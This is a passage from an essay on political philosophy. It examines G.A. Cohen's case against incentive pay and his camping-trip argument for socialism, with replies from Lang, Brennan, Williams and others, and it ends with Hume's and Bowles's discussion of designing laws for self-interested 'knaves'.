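A bigger limitation is that Cohen's argument doesn't apply to people who think they have a right to whatever others will freely pay them. They can tell the poor man that he has no claim on the £200,000. Cohen rejects that view, but he doesn't try to refute it here. He also discusses only pay for skill and effort, not investors' returns on capital.

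The kidnapper comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the parents would have their child if the kidnapper had never been born, whereas the poor would have £80,000 less without the consultant. Cohen doesn't claim that she is as bad as a kidnapper, but the comparison doesn't establish whether she owes anyone the extra hours. It does show that people can't excuse their own choices by pointing out that others have to adapt to them.

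Cohen also does not conclude that the government should raise the tax. If talented people will in fact work less, he thinks that refusing to pay them may be reckless, just as refusing to pay a kidnapper may be. He would call the lower tax a way to limit the damage from injustice. A defender of incentives who only wants to know which tax rate to choose can agree with all of this.

### May she think of herself?

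The consultant could say that she cares about the poor but doesn't have to devote her whole life to them. Scheffler calls this an agent-centred prerogative, meaning permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's. She might add that the poor man would do the same in her position.

Cohen is unimpressed by the addition. A slave-owner could truthfully tell a slave that most people born into slave-owning families keep slaves, but that wouldn't justify keeping them. Cohen accepts that people may favour themselves to a reasonable extent, but denies that this modest permission could justify the extremes of wealth and poverty in Britain at the time.

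He also denies that it can rescue Rawls. A government that follows the difference principle sets taxes at whatever level helps the worst off most, given how people will react. That level might leave the consultant with much more than a fair balance between her interests and theirs would give her, or with less. So if justice requires a fair balance, the difference principle is not the right way to find it.

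This works better as an answer to Rawls than to the consultant. Once Cohen allows her some self-interest, he can object only to how much she wants for herself. Her case also differs from another of his examples, a doctor who could get £40,000 for a hospital post and would need only about £15,000 to make up for its costs and burdens. If the doctor took £15,000, the hospital could spend the other £25,000 on something useful, and his working day would be the same. The consultant is giving up income for free time, which she might spend with her children. Keeping some of one's time for oneself seems much easier to justify than holding out for the highest pay for work one would gladly do for less.

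### Doctor or gardener

A similar reply appeals to the freedom to choose one's work. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, discusses Cohen's example of a woman, whom Lang calls Sarah, with these preferences, from best to worst:

- working as a doctor for £50,000 a year
- working as a gardener for £20,000
- working as a doctor for £20,000

Suppose everyone would earn £20,000 if pay were equal, and Sarah does far more good as a doctor than as a gardener. If society pays her £50,000 to practise medicine, it gives up equality. If it pays £20,000 for either job and lets her choose, she gardens and patients go without a doctor. If it orders her to practise medicine for £20,000, it takes away her freedom. So it seems no society can have equality, freedom and the benefit of Sarah's medical skill all at once.

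Cohen answers that Sarah could freely choose to be a doctor for £20,000 because she thinks it is right. A duty to do this would be no more objectionable a limit on her freedom than the duty not to murder, which nobody complains about.

Lang objects that this takes the duty for granted. A moral rule against sex before marriage is implausible partly because it would interfere with people's private lives even if no law enforced it. Similarly, the importance of choosing one's own work could be a reason to doubt that Sarah has a duty to be a doctor. Lang seems right. If Sarah does have the duty, she can't complain that it limits her freedom, but its effect on her freedom is relevant to whether she has it.

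Cohen has a better point about the £50,000. Holbo (2009) explains in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe* that Sarah can't plausibly claim she needs to garden to fulfil herself if she would give it up for another £30,000. Someone who did need to garden would refuse the higher salary too, so there would be no point in offering it. But Sarah may value gardening without needing it. People accept money to move to a city they like less, and we don't conclude that they never cared where they lived. Mackay (2015) defends incentive pay along these lines in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, arguing that the right to choose one's occupation can justify accepting it.

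Other critics ask why Cohen relies on Sarah's conscience. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues that Cohen's case against forced labour fails, given that he supports compulsory taxes. If the state may take Sarah's money to help the sick, it is not obvious why it may not take her working hours. One difference is that a tax lets her decide how to spend her days. Conscripting doctors would also have practical drawbacks, several of which Holbo mentions. Students might avoid biology for fear of being called up, patients would get sullen doctors, and officials would have to judge how much each person really hated medicine.

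Even if Sarah is conscientious, she needs to know whether doctors are scarce. In wartime, with wounded people lying in the street, she can see the shortage for herself. In peacetime, a high salary for doctors is one of the main ways people find out. If the government caps the salary and a shortage follows, Holbo thinks the sensible solution is to lift the cap, because one gardener can't end the shortage by becoming a doctor.

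The political theorist Joseph Carens suggested a way to keep this information. Employers would compete for workers by offering different salaries, but taxes would then leave everyone with about the same income. People would take the best-paid job they could do because they wanted to be useful and would use salaries to judge where they were needed. Holbo doubts that people would respond to pay differences that taxes would largely erase. One reader of his post replied that Cohen needs to show only that people could behave this way, not that they would. That may be enough for a theory of perfect justice, but a government setting taxes would also need to know how people are likely to behave.

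### Do duties of justice end with the law?

Rawls's defenders often say that Cohen applies the difference principle to the wrong thing. Rawls held that justice is mainly about the "basic structure", which Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009) explains as the way major institutions share out rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. On their view, if the laws and taxes are just, the consultant may earn what she can within them, much as a footballer may try to score as often as possible within the rules.

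Cohen replied in *Where the Action Is* that Rawls can't draw this line where he needs it. Rawls focused on the basic structure because it affects people's lives so deeply, but customs that no law enforces can do the same. If parents in some country routinely sent their sons to university and kept their daughters at home, that would surely be unjust, even if the law treated boys and girls alike. If Rawls counts the family as part of the basic structure, he has to count people's choices too, because family customs consist largely of those choices. If he counts only laws, he leaves out customs that do the kind of damage he was worried about.

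Cohen also says that Rawls expected more of citizens than obeying the law. Rawls compared a just society to a family whose members don't want to gain unless the others gain too. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen imagines two brothers in New York with well-being levels of 6 and 5. Moving to Chicago would raise these to 10 and 6, and moving to Boston would raise them to 8 and 7. If the better-off brother insists on Chicago, the other still gains by moving, but it would be odd to call that insistence brotherly when the other would do better in Boston. The consultant is like the brother who insists on Chicago. Rawls could avoid this objection by dropping the comparison with a family, but he would then be defending a less attractive society.

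The family example shows that private choices can be unjust. Cohen admits that it doesn't show that asking for high pay is unjust, and he relies on his original argument for that claim. Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, defends Rawls's focus on institutions. He argues that Cohen is wrong to think this focus leads either to meagre redistribution or to unrestrained selfishness.

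There is also a practical case for focusing on institutions. Anyone can check whether the consultant has paid her tax, but nobody else can tell whether she has asked for more than she needs. This is a good reason not to outlaw asking for too much, but a weaker reason to deny that she could be doing so. Parents can't measure exactly how fairly they treat their children either, and most people still think they should try to be fair.

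Cohen doesn't condemn every high earner. He compares them to a man who does no housework in a society where hardly any men do. The man is taking part in an unjust custom, but the pressure to conform is strong, and it would be wrong to blame him as if he had invented it. Similarly, a modest salary would be easier to accept if everyone with similar talents accepted one.

### The camping trip

In *Why Not Socialism* (2010), Cohen turns from high salaries to markets in general. He describes friends on a camping trip who share their equipment and divide the work so that everyone has a good time. Harry is very good at fishing and demands better fish than the others get. They tell him he works no harder than they do and they see no reason to reward his good fortune. Sylvia finds an apple tree and will share the apples only if she gets something in return, such as more room in the tent. The others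 find this obnoxious as well.

Cohen thinks most people would want to run a camping trip by sharing equipment and chores, and he asks why we shouldn't want to run a whole society the same way. He objects that markets usually work through greed and fear, with traders seeing other people as possible sources of money or as threats to their success. He grants that markets can make selfish people useful to one another, but he still finds the motives ugly.

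Cohen's description of market motives as greed and fear fits some markets better than others. A man selling used cars on commission may well see his customers and rivals that way, but it is less true of a plumber who has served the same street for twenty years. Cohen's camping trip is also easier to run than an economy, because it lasts only a week, the campers chose one another, and they probably rely on equipment bought in shops. Cohen knew that a country is harder to organise. He thought the main obstacle to socialism might be that nobody knows how to run a large economy on generosity, rather than that people lack it.

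Brennan replied in his book *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014) with a parody that replaces Cohen's campers with the village in the children's programme *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. Minnie Mouse has a hair-bow shop, and Clarabelle Cow owns a muffin factory. The villagers trade and own private property, and they are always kind to each other and help anyone in trouble. Brennan argues that Cohen compared socialism among good people with capitalism among ordinary selfish ones. If we imagine perfect people in both, it is no longer clear that socialism is better.

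Brennan also argues that perfect people would still want private property. Someone writing a novel or building a boat wants to leave the unfinished work out overnight without needing the group's permission. They would also still need prices, because Clarabelle can't learn whether the village is running short of flour just by being kind. And if some of them preferred to live like Cohen's campers, they could buy land together and do so.

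This is a good defence of markets but not of the profit motive. Minnie and Clarabelle trade without greed or fear, and Clarabelle would give up any profit at once if a neighbour needed help. So Brennan could grant everything Cohen says about motives. He shows that people can object to greed without wanting to abolish shops. Real markets may still encourage greed more than real alternatives would.

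### Does competition only change its form?

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued that the alternatives would not get rid of the motives that critics dislike. Williams (2026), in *You Can’t Abolish The Profit Motive*, accepts that a government can ban profit-seeking companies. But he thinks that competition for advantage and social standing is "conserved", so that people who can't compete for money will compete for something else. His evidence comes from groups that have rejected the profit motive:

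- Your Party, which Jeremy Corbyn and Zarah Sultana launched in Britain in 2025 to oppose capitalism, split into rival factions within months.
- Communist governments that abolished private profit ended up with fierce competition for political power and favour.
- The Western counterculture rejected consumerism, but developed its own ranks and fashions, and each new wave accused the last of selling out.
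- Some of the loudest campaigners for social justice have been very ambitious people, and have competed to seem more virtuous than one another.

These examples are good evidence that rejecting profit doesn't make people indifferent to status, but weaker evidence that the total amount of competition is conserved. Williams chose cases where competition was fierce, and several involve politics, which attracts people who want power. He would have to measure competition before and after a change to show that it stayed the same. The small group that runs a village library unpaid may quarrel, but it is hard to believe they compete as much as they would on a trading floor. Williams calls his law approximate, but the exceptions may be large.

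Other research suggests that how much people compete depends partly on circumstances. Defant (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socialism*, agrees that competition is part of human nature but reports that many people cooperate as long as others do. A few people who take advantage can cause the rest to stop cooperating, and a visible core of reliable people can encourage them to cooperate. If so, rules can change how selfishly people behave as well as what they compete for.

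Suppose, though, that Williams is right and people would seek status just as eagerly as they now seek money. One might conclude that profit-seeking is no worse than the alternatives:

1. People always compete for personal advantage.
2. If they can't compete for profit, they will compete for status or power.
3. So a society without profit-seeking would contain just as much selfish competition.
4. So profit-seeking is no worse than whatever would replace it.

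The last step doesn't follow, because two people can be equally selfish and do very different amounts of good or harm. One chemist may cure a disease to win a prize, while another ruins a colleague's reputation to get her laboratory. The result depends on what people have to do to win, and on who is worse off if they win.

Competing for profit is sometimes less harmful than competing for status or power. A baker can get richer by selling bread his customers are glad to buy, but a person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls. An official who competes for a dictator's favour may do it by denouncing his neighbours. Williams thinks attempts to abolish profit often push people into more destructive kinds of competition, and the history of communist governments supports him. This argument is stronger than the claim about conservation, but it depends on what would replace profit.

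In other cases status seems to work better than money. In the 2024 retest of Gneezy and Rustichini's fundraising experiment, pupils who were offered public recognition collected more than pupils who were paid 1 or 10 per cent of what they raised, though the researchers also stressed the task's importance to the recognition group. Cohen adds that inequality of status doesn't leave anyone cold or hungry the way inequality of money can, and that inequality of money tends to bring inequality of status with it anyway.

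Econlib (2005) complains that people who seek status often deceive themselves and others into thinking they have a higher motive. The post also reports a reply from the economist Tyler Cowen, who attributes to Thomas More the argument that people's need for approval is useful because, if nobody cared about honour or shame, only extreme punishments would keep people from breaking the law.

Societies can also limit what money can buy. In the essay for Chicago Booth, Rollert argues that people want money so much partly because it gives access to so many other things. He draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that different goods should go to people for different reasons. A swimmer who breaks a world record has earned a gold medal, but not a place at medical school, and a rich man should be able to buy neither. If money bought only better food and nicer furniture, people would have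 less reason to be ruthless about getting it. Bakers could still seek a profit, and no one would have to stop being ambitious.

### Laws for knaves

In an essay of 1741, David Hume endorsed the maxim that people designing a government should suppose every man to be a "knave", with no aim except his own interest. Good institutions would then make it in his interest to serve the public. Hume did not believe that everyone is a knave, and he thought it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact.

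Samuel Bowles (2016), in *How the Deadly Sin of Greed Was Rehabilitated as Self Interest*, traces the idea to Machiavelli, who wrote in the early sixteenth century that anyone who founds a republic must assume that all men are wicked. Greed had been a deadly sin in the Middle Ages, and Bowles thinks it became respectable largely because of the wars of the seventeenth century. After watching people kill one another over religion and honour, some thinkers decided that wanting only to get rich was fairly harmless.

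Hume's maxim that lawmakers should assume the worst of people is like the case for locking a front door. Most people who walk past would never steal, but a lock costs little and a burglary costs a lot. Likewise, little seems to be lost if lawmakers assume the worst and people turn out to be honest.

Bowles, who co-wrote the survey of 50 experiments on separability, objects that more may be lost than Hume realised. A law, unlike a lock, might make people less honest. Bowles is thinking of the experiments on crowding out when he says that treating citizens as knaves may lead them to act like knaves.

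Suppose a country has 1,000 taxpayers, and 100 of them cheat. A harsh new law with constant inspections stops 80 of the cheats. But it also annoys the 900 honest taxpayers, and 100 of them begin to hide income where the inspectors can't find it. The country now has 120 cheats. If only 50 honest taxpayers had begun to hide income, the country would have had 70 cheats, and the law would have been worth having by that measure.

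In *The Moral Economy* (2016), Bowles describes how the Boston fire department ended unlimited paid sick days in December 2001. The commissioner set a limit of 15 a year and said he would cut the pay of anyone who took more. The number of firefighters who called in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold, and in the following year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. They may have felt that the department no longer trusted them, and that a sick day was now something they were owed. But they were also in a dispute with the commissioner, who had cancelled their holiday bonuses, so many may simply have been protesting.

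Incentives don't always have this effect. When Ireland put a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, people cut their use by more than 90 per cent within weeks. Bowles points out that the government had first explained how the bags were spoiling the countryside, so shoppers could see the tax as a reminder to help rather than as an accusation. Since the tax and the publicity came together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. Shoppers may also have found it easy enough to bring a bag from home.

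So Bowles's reply doesn't show that laws should assume everyone is good. If a tax office never checked returns, knaves would soon take advantage. But a law can guard against knaves without treating everyone as one. For example, the tax office could check a small random sample of returns, assume that a first mistake is innocent, and save heavy fines for repeat offenders.

Such checks may even help keep people honest, if many of them cooperate only as long as others do. A taxpayer who is happy to pay her share may stop if she sees her neighbour cheat every year. When the tax office fines the neighbour, it gives him a selfish reason to pay and assures her that she isn't a fool for being honest.
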